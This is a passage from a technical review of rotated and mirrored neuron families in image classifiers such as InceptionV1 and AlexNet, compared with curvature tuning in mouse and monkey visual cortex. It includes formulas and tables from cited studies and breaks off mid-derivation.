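The sum repeats every 180 degrees, like the response of a complex Gabor. Both require the ReLU to act on each input neuron before the outputs are added, because the neurons' opposite weighted sums would otherwise cancel.

The calculation gives limited support for treating the neurons as units. It requires opposite pairs of rectified neurons, but it would work just as well if every pair were turned by 10 degrees, so it gives no reason to single out the family's actual preferred orientations.

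It also complicates the idea that a single continuous object underlies the neurons. The family's activations trace a loop as a texture boundary turns through 360 degrees. A neuron such as 3b:345 treats opposite points on that loop as nearly equivalent, so the variable it responds to completes two cycles per turn. Other neurons may still need to distinguish all 360 degrees. For instance, a neuron that detects fine texture surrounded by coarse texture would need input that distinguishes the fine side from the coarse side all the way around. The team lists a centre-surround texture detector, 3b:276, among the neurons that use the family.

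### Counterparts in other networks

The team found similar neurons at similar depths in three other networks. Depth here is the layer's index divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

These are individual neurons, not combinations fitted to resemble the InceptionV1 family. In each network they cover the full circle, although their preferred orientations differ slightly. The team also found a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. The factorization gave a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, again with nearly opposite spatial maps.

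The neurons cover the range of orientations in each network, but their exact angles vary between networks. This would be expected if training favours covering the range and leaves each neuron's angle partly to chance. The evidence is limited because the researchers were looking for matches to a family they already knew, and similar training photographs could produce similar neurons in different architectures.

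In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in ResNet-18 without singling out particular neurons. They collected the ImageNet photographs that most strongly excite the InceptionV1 family (the top 0.001%). They then trained linear probes, which classify an image from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, to distinguish these photographs from random ones. The probes did best in the middle layers and worse in the earliest and latest, which fits the Distill findings.

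A probe might succeed by detecting any boundary. To check, Konz and colleagues trained other probes to distinguish the high-low photographs from ones that excite boundary and curve neurons. These probes were right about 75–90% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had only 20 photographs, so each one accounts for 5 percentage points of a single network's accuracy, but the results are averages over five networks.

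They also retrained the networks without the 10,000 training photographs that seemed to matter most for the probe's answers, and the probes' accuracy did not change. ResNet-18 apparently does not learn the pattern from a few special pictures of fur or mesh, although such a small test set could easily hide a modest effect.

Probes that could use only a few neurons did noticeably worse than probes that could use the whole layer. This may not count against dedicated neurons, because Konz and colleagues pooled photographs from the whole family. Their examples therefore contain texture changes in many directions, and if ResNet-18 has a separate neuron for each direction, a probe restricted to one of them should miss most of the examples. A separate probe for each direction would be a fairer test.

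### Two-part neurons in the mouse

Entezari and Bair's prediction about the visual cortex now has some support from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used these models to design new images, which they showed to the mice the next day while recording the same neurons. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

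For each neuron, they first generated the image that should excite it most, then 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted maximum response. The neuron requires the features that all 20 images share and tolerates changes in the rest. In tests on 500 neurons from eight mice, these images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than predicted.

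Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part responds to a fixed pattern, and the other responds to almost any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. Images with this two-part structure evoked 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that filled the whole receptive field with one texture.

The two parts also tend to prefer different frequencies. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part, and in about 5% it preferred lower ones. Ding and colleagues then took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with striped gratings. In the models, 99.1% of the neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary. The preferred boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2%, in orientation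 alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

Three-quarters of the grating images contained a boundary, so a majority preferring one would not be remarkable by itself. The comparison with simulated versions of Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, which respond to edges and stripes, is more persuasive. After the same procedure, 83.3% of the simulated simple cells and 75% of the complex cells preferred a single uniform grating, which makes it less likely that the convolutional models created the preference for boundaries. However, the mice were not shown the bird-shaped gratings.

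Ding and colleagues write that the frequency difference "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors. Andreas Tolias, who worked on the study, compares their function in a University of Göttingen press release. He says the two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which help to separate an object from its background. The neurons and the detectors match well in this function.

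The mouse neurons resemble the InceptionV1 detectors less closely in the details. The InceptionV1 detectors combine two factors that both mostly ignore the angle of a texture, and their weights treat the two sides almost symmetrically. In the mouse neurons, only one side tolerates variation in the texture. When Ding and colleagues let both sides vary like textures, the resulting images resembled the originals less and excited the neurons less. A mouse neuron of this kind is therefore closer to a texture detector joined to a pattern detector than to a detector that only compares frequencies.

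The match also concerns individual neurons, not a family. The InceptionV1 neurons are an example of tiling because their preferred directions cover the circle. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the preferred directions of the two-part neurons do the same.

It is also unclear whether mouse cortex and InceptionV1 build these neurons in the same way. Using a detailed map of connections in one mouse's cortex, Ding and colleagues compared 19 neurons with the neurons they send signals to, across 706 connected pairs. The receiving neurons tolerated more variation than the sending ones. That fits tolerance building up gradually, but an equivalent of the InceptionV1 circuit would need more specific wiring, with one group of inputs for fine texture and another for coarse, both shared by neurons tuned to different directions.

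## Colour contrast detectors, and where rotated families give way to others

Colour contrast detectors respond to a border with one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. They appear in the first layer of InceptionV1. Like high-low frequency detectors, they are tuned to the direction of a change, but they also differ in which pair of hues they prefer, so the family has to cover two variables.

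Hue is circular, like orientation. On the usual colour wheel, green is at 120 degrees and a purplish magenta is opposite it, at 300. Take a neuron that responds to green on the right and purple on the left. If both hues change to their opposites, purple is on the right and green is on the left. Turning the original pattern by half a turn has the same result. Olah and colleagues write this as

(hue + 180, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180)

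A simple model of such a neuron has the same property. If its preferred hue is h₀ and its preferred orientation is o₀, let its response be

r(h, o) = max(0, cos(h − h₀) · cos(o − o₀))

Adding 180 degrees to one angle reverses the sign of the product, and adding it to both leaves the product unchanged. Real neurons are less regular, but first-layer neurons should behave somewhat like this because their pre-activations are weighted sums of red, green and blue values.

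A family's activations trace a loop when only orientation changes, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) when hue changes too.

### What a second variable costs

Covering a second variable multiplies the number of neurons needed. With 20 orientations 18 degrees apart and six hues 60 degrees apart, there are 120 combinations. The identity makes each combination the same as one other, so 60 neurons are enough. Covering four sizes as well would take 240 neurons, nearly as many as mixed3a has.

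The first layer has far fewer neurons available. If Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors make up 85% of its 64 neurons, and 28 are Gabor filters, about 26 are colour contrast detectors. Divided among three pairs of opposite hues, these would cover eight or nine orientations per pair, about 42 degrees apart. This coarse spacing can work because the neurons are broadly tuned. In the model above, even a border midway between the preferred hues and orientations would produce about 80% of the maximum response in the nearest neuron.

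Rotational symmetry in a pattern reduces the range of orientations its detectors have to cover. A cross-hatched texture has two sets of lines at right angles, so a quarter turn swaps them and the texture looks the same. Hatch detectors therefore have to cover only 90 degrees.

| Pattern | Looks the same after | Neurons needed at 18-degree steps |
|---|---|---|
| curve | a full turn | 20 |
| line | half a turn | 10 |
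| cross-hatching | a quarter turn | 5 |
| colour contrast, six hues | a full turn, or half a turn with the hues exchanged | 60 |

These numbers are for complete, evenly spaced families, but Olah and colleagues report that some families in InceptionV1 are missing rotated copies. Strictly, such a family is not equivariant, because some rotations of the image should move the strongest response to a neuron that does not exist. In practice, the neighbouring neurons partly compensate. If the ten-unit model of coarse coding lost its unit at 0 degrees, a curve at that angle would still produce a response of 0.35 in each of the two neighbouring units. Later neurons could still compute the angle, but a bold curve in the gap would be harder to distinguish from a faint one.

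Other families vary in ways that do not form a cycle. InceptionV1 has versions of the same dog-head detector for short and long snouts, and versions of the same feature for humans and dogs. Snout length does not return to its starting point as rotation does, and no simple operation on the image turns a human into a dog. Olah's team considers these families equivariant only in a loose sense.

### Reading one variable and ignoring the other

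Line detectors use colour contrast across the line, whatever the two hues are. In the model, suppose that a line detector adds up six colour contrast detectors with the same preferred orientation and preferred hues 60 degrees apart. Their sum is

S(h, o) = k(h) · |cos(o − o₀)|

where k(h) stays between 1.73 and 2 for every hue. The sum hardly depends on hue, and it repeats every 180 degrees even though each input repeats only every 360. Half a turn exchanges the hues, which makes no difference to a sum over all of them. A line also looks the same after half a turn, so pooling over hue gives the line detector the period it needs.

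Colour centre-surround units respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, at any rotation. To detect a green centre on purple, a unit needs input from detectors of green on the right at the left edge of the centre, from detectors of green on the left at its right edge, and so on around the ring. A unit for a purple centre on green can use the same detectors with their positions swapped. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the high-low frequency circuit with inputs and outputs exchanged.

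They also describe a circuit that creates orientation tuning and then immediately discards some of it. The network combines neurons that respond to colour in general with neurons that respond to black and white to form detectors for colour on one side and no colour on the other. The next layer combines these detectors into centre-surround units.

The centre-surround units still differ in hue, and such families continue up to the seventh or eighth layer. Each unit receives a positive weight from the unit of the same hue in the previous layer, negative weights from units of slightly different hues, and weights near zero from units of very different hues. In early layers, the weights from units of very different hues are also negative.

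This circuit is better evidence than the curve circuit that the network uses its neurons as units. Early curve detectors with similar orientations all excite the same later curve detector, whereas here the detectors for the nearest hues inhibit the later one. However, the weights could also follow a smooth function of hue with a narrow peak and a dip on either side, which would sharpen a representation of hue as a position on a loop. Olah's team also chose these units for their simple weights, and some others respond to a range of hues and have more complicated weights.

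### From rotated copies to mirrored pairs

In the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right mirrored pairs become common. Olah and colleagues show pairs of detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, for S-curves and their mirror images, and for a human to the left or right of an animal. In the human-and-animal pair, human detectors excite a unit from one side of its window and inhibit it from the other, while dog detectors do the reverse. The mirrored unit has the same weights flipped. Later neurons can also combine a pair, for example by pooling left-facing and right-facing dog head detectors to detect dog heads facing either way.

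Mirroring has only two states, so a pair of neurons covers it completely, with no intermediate angles to share. A dog can turn its head gradually from left to right, but that is a rotation in three dimensions, and a mirrored pair alone does not show that the network represents it continuously.

The change with depth makes sense for a network trained on photographs. Short edges occur at every angle, but whole dogs are rarely upside down and often face left or right. Mirroring so doesn't change the category of most photographs, and networks are routinely trained on mirrored copies as well.

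Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, tested a whole network for mirrored pairs without picking any neurons. They flipped every filter from left to right, reordered the channels to match the original network as closely as possible, and averaged the weights of the two versions. If every filter is symmetric or has an exact mirrored twin, averaging changes nothing. Otherwise accuracy falls, and they measured the fall as

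barrier = (a − a_mid) / a

where a is the mean accuracy of the two versions and a_mid is the accuracy of the averaged network.

| Network and training | Barrier |
|---|---|
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10, no mirrored images | 5.0% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10, mirrored images added | 4.0% |
| VGG11, also penalised if mirroring changed its output | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, older recipe | 3.8% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, newer recipe | 5.5% |

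Averaging reduced the newer ResNet50's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 20 points when two separately trained ResNet50s are merged. This is good evidence that all the layers have mirrored structure, since a mismatch in any of them would hurt the averaged network. Leaving out mirrored training images made little difference in VGG11, probably because ordinary photographs already show objects facing both ways. But four networks trained without category labels had barriers of 8% to 17%, even though they were also trained on mirrored images.

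*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves that if a network as a whole respects a symmetry, there is an equivalent choice of weights for which each layer respects it too. The proof assumes that the network's function determines its weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering neurons. Nobody has proved this assumption for deep ReLU networks in general, and the theory does not cover the shortcut connections in ResNets.

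Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an added penalty for treating mirrored images differently. In the tanh networks, most first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. They then fitted a linear map to predict a layer's response to a mirrored image from its response to the original. In a tanh classifier, the map's typical relative error after the first layer was 0.08 for left-right mirroring and 0.48 for up-down mirroring, which the penalty did not cover.

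The theorem is much less useful for explaining the curve detectors. An image classifier's output is nearly the same for a photograph and its mirror image, but it can change when the photograph is rotated by 36 degrees. The classifier's early layers still contain rotated families, so these probably come from the edges and curves in small patches of the image rather than from a symmetry of the whole task.

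### A network with sixteen imposed rotations

Olah and colleagues forced half of the neurons in one network to come in 16 rotated copies, 22.5 degrees apart, which provides one check on the Distill team's sorting. That network's version of mixed3b contained counterparts of the curve, boundary and oriented fur detectors, as well as divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out.

The researchers fixed the number of copies, but training determined which pattern each set of copies detected, so the result supports the view that a curve or a boundary at an arbitrary angle is useful to detect at this depth. But because the researchers supplied the copies, their presence is not evidence that an ordinary network tends to learn rotated copies, space them evenly or leave no gaps.

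The comparison was also informal, because the team matched families by eye and knew which ones it hoped to find. In a stricter test, someone who did not know which network was which would match the families, then count those in each network that had no counterpart in the other.

The lack of tuning may not be the only reason for the network's very low accuracy. A layer as wide as mixed3b, with 480 neurons, would have room for only 15 patterns in 16 copies each, and InceptionV1 has fewer rotated copies in its later layers. Because the network's accuracy is so low, it is unclear whether a good classifier with the same constraint would learn the same families.

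A network with built-in rotational symmetry can still be accurate. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists an error of 0.68% for one such network on a benchmark of handwritten digits turned to random angles, and 1.14% for a large vision transformer that the team fine-tuned on the same digits. Unlike ordinary photographs, these digits occur at every angle.

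### Measuring rotated copies across a whole layer

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, set out to replace the Distill team's manual search with an automatic one. They rotate an image X and compare the output of channel c with the rotated outputs of all channels for the original image:

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f(gX)_c , g·f(X)_c′ )

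Here g is the rotation, f(X)_c′ is the output grid of channel c′, and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. A separate invariance score compares channel c only with itself. If the first score is well above the invariance score, the layer contains rotated copies in different channels.

They applied this to 2,000 ImageNet photographs and six pretrained networks, including Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1. In the early parts of all six, the score for matching any channel was higher than the invariance score, and the difference was smaller in the late parts. This agrees with the Distill team's findings in InceptionV1. For shifts in position, the two scores were the same, so the networks had not learned separate channels for different positions. The four convolutional networks had more rotated copies in their intermediate layers than the two networks without standard convolutions.

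Bruintjes and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits in three ways: upright, randomly turned by multiples of 90 degrees, and turned with the angle as part of the label. Rotation scores fell with depth in all three cases, differing visibly only near the end of the network. The rotated copies in early layers evidently do not depend on rotated training images or on a task that requires the angle. Upright digits already contain strokes in many directions, which may be enough to produce these copies.

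The method handles only multiples of 90 degrees, because other rotations do not map a square grid onto itself. In a family of ten evenly spaced curve detectors, rotating one by 90 degrees would put it halfway between two others, 18 degrees from each, so the score would understate how regular the family is. A hatch detector would count as invariant, since rotating it by 90 degrees leaves its pattern unchanged. Taking the best match among many channels also raises the score somewhat by chance.

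Gruver and colleagues instead measured the effect of very small rotations. They rotated the image slightly, ran the network, undid the rotation on any output that was still an image-like grid, and calculated how fast the result changed. The rate is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. Across 410 pretrained classifiers, more accurate networks had smaller equivariance errors for shifts, with a similar trend for rotation. Convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers of the same accuracy. Gruver's team traced much of the error to aliasing, in which a grid too coarse to record fine detail turns it into false coarse detail. Each layer's share of the error was nearly the same for shifts and rotations.

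By contrast, Bruintjes and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and rotation scores in the layers before the final pooling step. The two results are compatible, because a classifier's output can stay stable when a photograph tilts slightly even if its channels do not match after a quarter turn. Six networks are also too few to establish a correlation.

The small-rotation measure also assumes that rotating the image only rotates each channel's grid, but in a rotated family the activity moves from one channel to another as well. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) tested the measure on networks with exact built-in symmetry of this kind, and the measure gave large errors for all of them.

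The SEIS score, introduced in *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026), has a similar problem. It compares the spatial patterns in a layer before and after a transformation. In a ResNet-18, the equivariance score started at about 0.95 and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. But each test image combined a small rotation with a shift and a change of size, so the trend is not specific to rotation. Schlesinger and colleagues also found that the equivariance score drops when a rotation mixes channels, even if no information is lost.

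Their own method calculates how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of images, does the same for the rotated images, and compares the two sets of similarities. This avoids having to specify how the channels should change. If rotation only reorders the neurons, the similarities stay the same and the score is 1. On sets of points in the plane, the distance from a perfect score was 0 for a network with exact symmetry, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained on rotated examples, 0.042 for one trained without them and 0.46 for an untrained one.

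A score of 1 does not establish that a layer has rotated copies, because the score would also be 1 if rotation acted on a compact code spread across all the neurons. The channel-matching score of Bruintjes and colleagues can detect rotated copies because it compares individual neurons. Schlesinger and colleagues tested six kinds of task and found that training on rotated examples usually raised the score in the last layer. Colourising photographs was an exception, they think because it relies more on texture than on position.

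## Curvature tuning in AlexNet compared with monkey area V4

Neuroscientists found curve-tuned units in an image classifier before the Distill team published its work on InceptionV1. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, with shapes that physiologists had already shown to monkeys. They fitted one formula to every unit rather than sorting units by eye, and compared the fits with those for cells in area V4, a middle stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. The formula has separate terms for curvature and angle, so it can help test whether different units in a network respond to different curvatures as well as different orientations.

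### A product of two bell curves

The formula comes from *Shape Representation in Area V4* (Pasupathy and Connor, 2001), a study based on recordings from 109 V4 cells in two rhesus monkeys. The 366 stimuli were silhouettes such as crescents, teardrops and stars, most shown at several orientations. Each cell responded to very different shapes, but the shapes it responded to most strongly usually shared a feature in one part of the outline, such as a sharp point at the bottom left.

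Pasupathy and Connor divided each outline into four to eight pieces and gave each piece two numbers. Its angular position a is its direction from the centre of the shape, with 0 degrees at the right and 90 at the top. Its curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point. A true corner has infinite curvature, so they compressed the raw curvature κ into this range:

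c = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.125κ)) − 1

The predicted response to a shape is

R = k · max over j of [ exp(−(c_j − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_j − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

where j runs over the pieces of the outline. The cell's preferred curvature is μ_c and its preferred position is μ_a. The two σ values set the widths of the bell curves, and k sets the overall strength. Only the piece that best matches the cell's preferences counts.

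One cell had a preferred position of 229.6 degrees (bottom left) with a width of 26.7 degrees, and a preferred curvature of 1.0 with a width of 0.42. One of its best stimuli had three sharp points and a dent on the left. With k = 1, the formula gives:

| Piece of the outline | Position term | Curvature term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| point at 225° | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| point at 135° | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
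| point at 0° | below 0.001 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| dent at 180°, curvature −0.3 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The predicted response is therefore 0.99. If the shape turns 45 degrees anticlockwise, its points move to 45, 180 and 270 degrees, and the prediction drops to 0.32. Blunting the point at 225 degrees to a curvature of 0.75 lowers the prediction only to 0.83.

For this cell, predicted and actual responses had a correlation of 0.70. The median over all cells was 0.46, compared with 0.21 for a formula based on the orientation of edges. Pasupathy and Connor estimated that noise made up about 42% of the variance in the responses, so even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.76 for an average cell.

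### Which angles and curvatures V4 covers

The cells' preferred positions covered the full circle and did not depart significantly from an even spread (P = 0.79), though with 109 cells the test could have missed moderate clustering. Preferred curvatures ranged from concave to convex but were concentrated towards sharp points. The lack of sharp notches among the stimuli may have exaggerated this bias, although an earlier experiment that included them showed it too. These results apply only to some V4 cells, because the researchers often skipped cells that seemed to respond only to the orientation of a bar.

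In these silhouettes, a curve at the top almost always bulges upwards, so a cell that prefers curves at the top of a shape is hard to tell apart from one that prefers upward-facing curves anywhere. The second preference is closer to how the Distill team describes InceptionV1's curve detectors. To separate the two possibilities, Pasupathy and Connor tested 29 cells using teardrops whose points varied in both direction and placement. In 23 of the cells, the best placement shifted as the point turned, keeping the tip in about the same place relative to the shape's centre, so position within the object evidently matters to many V4 cells.

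Pasupathy and Connor (2002), in *Population coding of shape in area V4*, then tried to reconstruct shapes from the responses of the same 109 cells. They weighted each cell's preferred curvature and position by its response, then smoothed the results into a surface. The peaks of this surface were close to the main features of the outline, with median errors of about 4 degrees in position and 0.07 in curvature across 49 shapes. These figures somewhat understate the error, since they measure the distance from each peak to the nearest point on the true curve.

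The researchers supplied part of the tiling in the reconstruction themselves. Their sample was sparse in places, so they added seven rotated copies of every cell, at steps of 45 degrees, for a total of 872 cells. The complete rotated family is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one. They report similar results without the copies, and they found no significant link between the curvature and the position that a cell preferred.

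Rotating a shape does not change its curvatures, so rotation could not fill gaps in curvature. Few cells preferred broad bulges, which made the reconstructions less accurate. In one shape, a gentle bulge had a curvature of 0.075 but produced a peak at 0.25.

### The same shapes in AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, followed by three fully connected ones, FC6 to FC8. Pospisil and colleagues showed it 362 white silhouettes on a black background, each at most 32 pixels across. They fitted the V4 formula to each unit by trying 65,536 combinations of preferred values and widths. In the convolutional layers they tested only the central position of each channel, since the other positions use the same weights.

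The reported total of 22,096 units counts a neuron again after each later step, such as the ReLU or pooling. Without these repeats, the count is 10,568 neurons, of which only 1,376 are in convolutional layers. A distribution over the whole network therefore mostly reflects the fully connected layers. The team excluded units that responded to far fewer or far more of the shapes than V4 cells do. About 13% of units did not respond to any shape.

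| Group | Correlation with the best-fitting formula |
|---|---|
| V4 cells, fitted again by the same method | median 0.48 |
| trained AlexNet, Conv2 to FC8 | medians somewhat above V4's, best unit about 0.78 |
| AlexNet with random weights | about 14% of units above 0.5, none near the top of the trained range |
| trained AlexNet, responses shuffled among shapes | 99% of units below 0.07 |

Fits improved modestly with depth. Conv1 had much lower values because the shapes were too large for its 11-pixel windows. Noise in the V4 recordings probably explains why AlexNet's fits were better than V4's. After a correction for noise, V4's median was higher than that of every AlexNet layer.

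A correlation slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of learned tuning, because roughly one in seven units in the random network also exceeds 0.5. A random filter that happens to weight one side of its window more heavily might already favour shapes that stick out on that side. The best fits are stronger evidence, because only the trained network had them.

Pospisil and colleagues also tested whether single AlexNet units could predict the responses of V4 cells. In cross-validated tests, the formula did better for 56 of the 109 cells and an AlexNet unit did better for the other 53, but most of these differences were not significant. The formula and the units seem to capture much the same part of the cells' responses, since the median correlation between a cell and its AlexNet unit was only 0.29 after the team removed what the formula explained.

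### Moving the shapes

A V4 cell keeps much of its shape preference when the shape moves within its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. Convolution does not guarantee this for a single unit, because a shape that moves produces the same response at a different position in the channel. Pospisil and colleagues measured this by moving the shapes sideways in two-pixel steps and calculating

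TI = Σ_{i≠j} Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ_{i≠j} SD(p_i) · SD(p_j)

where p_i lists the unit's responses to every shape at position i. The value is 1 if the pattern of preferences stays the same everywhere, even if the responses become weaker, and 0 if preferences at different positions are unrelated.

Only the last four layers, from Conv5 on, had median invariance close to or above that of 39 V4 cells from another study. Invariance was much lower with random weights, so pooling alone does not produce the invariance seen in the trained network.

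The test exposed a problem with unit 113 in Conv2, one of the best-fitting units. The curvature formula fit its responses with a correlation of nearly 0.8 and characterized it as a detector of sharp points at the upper left. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, but its shape preferences were almost unrelated to those at the centre. The photographs that excited it most contained lines at one angle, whether or not the lines belonged to the edge of an object. Unit 113 is probably an oriented line filter that responds to pointed shapes because their long sides line up with it. A unit can therefore fit the curvature formula well without being tuned to curvature.

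The candidates in Conv3 to Conv5 are more convincing, because the photographs that excited them most more often showed parts of object boundaries. Unit 144 in Conv5, for example, responded to wolf ears and steeples, and rounded forms suppressed it. In the fully connected layers, shape was only part of what the units responded to. For the ten best candidates in FC8, the best photograph excited a unit more than eight times as strongly as the best silhouette, compared with about twice as strongly in Conv2 to Conv4.

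### Clustering among AlexNet's best candidates

Pospisil and colleagues list fitted values for 16 example units but do not report how preferred angles and curvatures are distributed across all units. The examples do not look like an evenly spaced family. All nine from Conv5 onwards prefer an angular position of 89 or 112 degrees, near the top of the shape. These are neighbouring values on the grid of angles the team searched, about 22.5 degrees apart.

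The same bias appears in the photographs. Many of the best candidates in the fully connected layers responded to round tops, such as those of golf balls, or to the dip between two upright ears. This agrees with the finding that rotated copies become less common in the later layers of InceptionV1, since animals in photographs are mostly upright. However, the researchers chose these examples for their V4-like tuning, so the cluster could be less pronounced across all units in these layers.

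Five of the 16 units have an angular width of 171 degrees, the largest value the search allowed, so their preferred angles mean very little. A unit this broad still responds at 57% of its maximum when its preferred curvature is on the opposite side of the shape. Two of the five are circle detectors, for which such broad tuning makes sense. Another, unit 156 in Conv3, responded in photographs to the lower borders of pale objects such as dog paws, so it apparently prefers one side. Its fit also has the narrowest curvature width the search allowed. Because both widths are at the search limits, the formula probably describes this unit poorly, despite a correlation of 0.67.

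### Whether curvature is tiled separately

Covering curvature as well as angle would multiply the number of neurons needed, as covering hue does for colour contrast detectors. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors avoid most of this increase because each tolerates a wide range of radii, so they divide up only orientation among themselves.

The V4 cell in the worked example is also more selective for angle than for curvature. It responds at more than half its maximum over about 63 degrees, or 17% of the circle, and over curvatures from about 0.5 to 1, or 38% of the range tested. But V4 cells differ in their preferred curvature, while InceptionV1's curve detectors differ mainly in orientation. The evidence that cells cover both variables is therefore stronger for V4, though they cover curvature unevenly. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* likewise treats the degree of curvature and its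 orientation as two properties that a V4 neuron can be selective for.

Evenness is harder to define for curvature than for orientation because the spacing of preferred curvatures depends on how a researcher compresses the scale. Cells that look crowded near 1 would spread out if the formula compressed sharp curves less.

AlexNet's circle detectors suggest another way to cover the range of curvatures. Unit 334 in Conv3 has a narrow curvature width of 0.12 and almost no preference for angle, the reverse of an InceptionV1 curve detector. A set of such units for circles of different sizes would cover curvature without needing a separate unit for each orientation. InceptionV1 also has circle detectors of different sizes, in different layers. Curvature may therefore be spread over several kinds of neuron and several layers, in which case a search for a single family would miss it.

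The product formula could also miss a real dependence between the two variables. It gives a unit the same angular width at every curvature, whereas InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to tighter curves over a wider range of orientations. A full map of responses to both variables would be a better test than two separate widths. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests curve features on drawings that vary in both angle and curvature, but keeps only the strongest response at each angle, so the resulting plot can reveal tiling of orientation but not of curvature.

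### From well-fitted units to a family

A high correlation shows that one bump on a map of curvature and angle summarises a unit's responses to these silhouettes, but not how the unit computes them, because two different mechanisms can fit almost equally well. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compares a model that first computes which way a contour curves with one that goes straight from edge orientations to shapes. The first had a median correlation of 0.71 on the shapes used for fitting and 0.60 on new ones, and the second had 0.72 and 0.57.

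It also doesn't show that the cells mainly signal curvature. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* used network models of V4 cells to design images that should excite the cells most, then tested them in monkeys. The preferred patterns included textures, repeating patterns and apparently eye-like features as well as curves. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) notes that earlier studies usually tested such properties one at a time, which left it unclear how they combine in a single neuron.

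*Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4* (Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw, 2026) reports that simple classifiers identified natural silhouettes from V4 population activity about twice as accurately as synthetic ones without natural cues. In ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, local cues such as curvature raised accuracy by 43.5% and overall shape cues raised it by 63.1%. The benefit was smaller in AlexNet. This is a conference abstract about recordings from one monkey, but it suggests that a list of curvatures around an outline leaves out much of what identifies an object.

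Describing one unit's tuning doesn't show whether it belongs to a family. A unit that prefers a sharp point at the top could be one of eight similar units tuned to different orientations, or it could be the only one, perhaps because it helps detect ears, which point upwards. Since most of the silhouettes appear at eight orientations, a researcher could take one unit's responses to all the shapes and look for another unit in the same layer that responds the same way when every shape is rotated by 45 degrees. Pasupathy and Connor had to assume that such counterparts exist in V4 when they copied their V4 cells, and this search would test the same assumption in AlexNet.

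## Why ReLU neurons favour rotated copies over a compact code

An angle θ fits into two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, yet InceptionV1 has ten neurons for curves and fifteen for texture changes. Two neurons with pre-activations of s cos θ and s sin θ could even record a curve's strength s as well as its angle. The main obstacle to this compact code is the ReLU. A curve of strength 1 at 135 degrees gives

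(cos 135°, sin 135°) = (−0.71, 0.71)

and the ReLU turns this into (0, 0.71). A fainter curve at 90 degrees, with a strength of 0.71, gives exactly the same output. Curves between 180 and 270 degrees give (0, 0), as if there were no curve. Only angles between 0 and 90 degrees survive intact.

Adding two neurons with pre-activations of −s cos θ and −s sin θ recovers the negative values that ReLU sets to zero. The four neurons peak at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so they are rotated copies. Three copies spaced 120 degrees apart would not be enough, because only one would respond over some ranges of angles, and a later layer could not separate angle from strength there.

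A large bias would also preserve the compact code. If each of the two neurons had a bias of 1, curves with strengths up to 1 would never make its pre-activation negative, and the ReLU would change nothing. But both neurons would be active almost everywhere, including where there is no curve. The curve detectors do not work this way, judging by 3b:379, which is inactive most of the time.

The ReLU constraint requires only four neurons, so it can't fully explain why there are ten. Another reason may be that a pair of numbers can represent only one angle at a time. Curves at 0 and 90 degrees in the same place add up to (1, 1), the same as a single curve at 45 degrees with a strength of 1.41. More narrowly tuned neurons can represent both curves, though imperfectly, because opposing curve detectors inhibit each other.

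### Which changes pass through a ReLU

Suppose that turning the image by 36 degrees always changes a layer's pre-activations from x to Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Suppose too that some invertible matrix B describes the change in the outputs after the ReLU. Then

ReLU(Ax) = B · ReLU(x)

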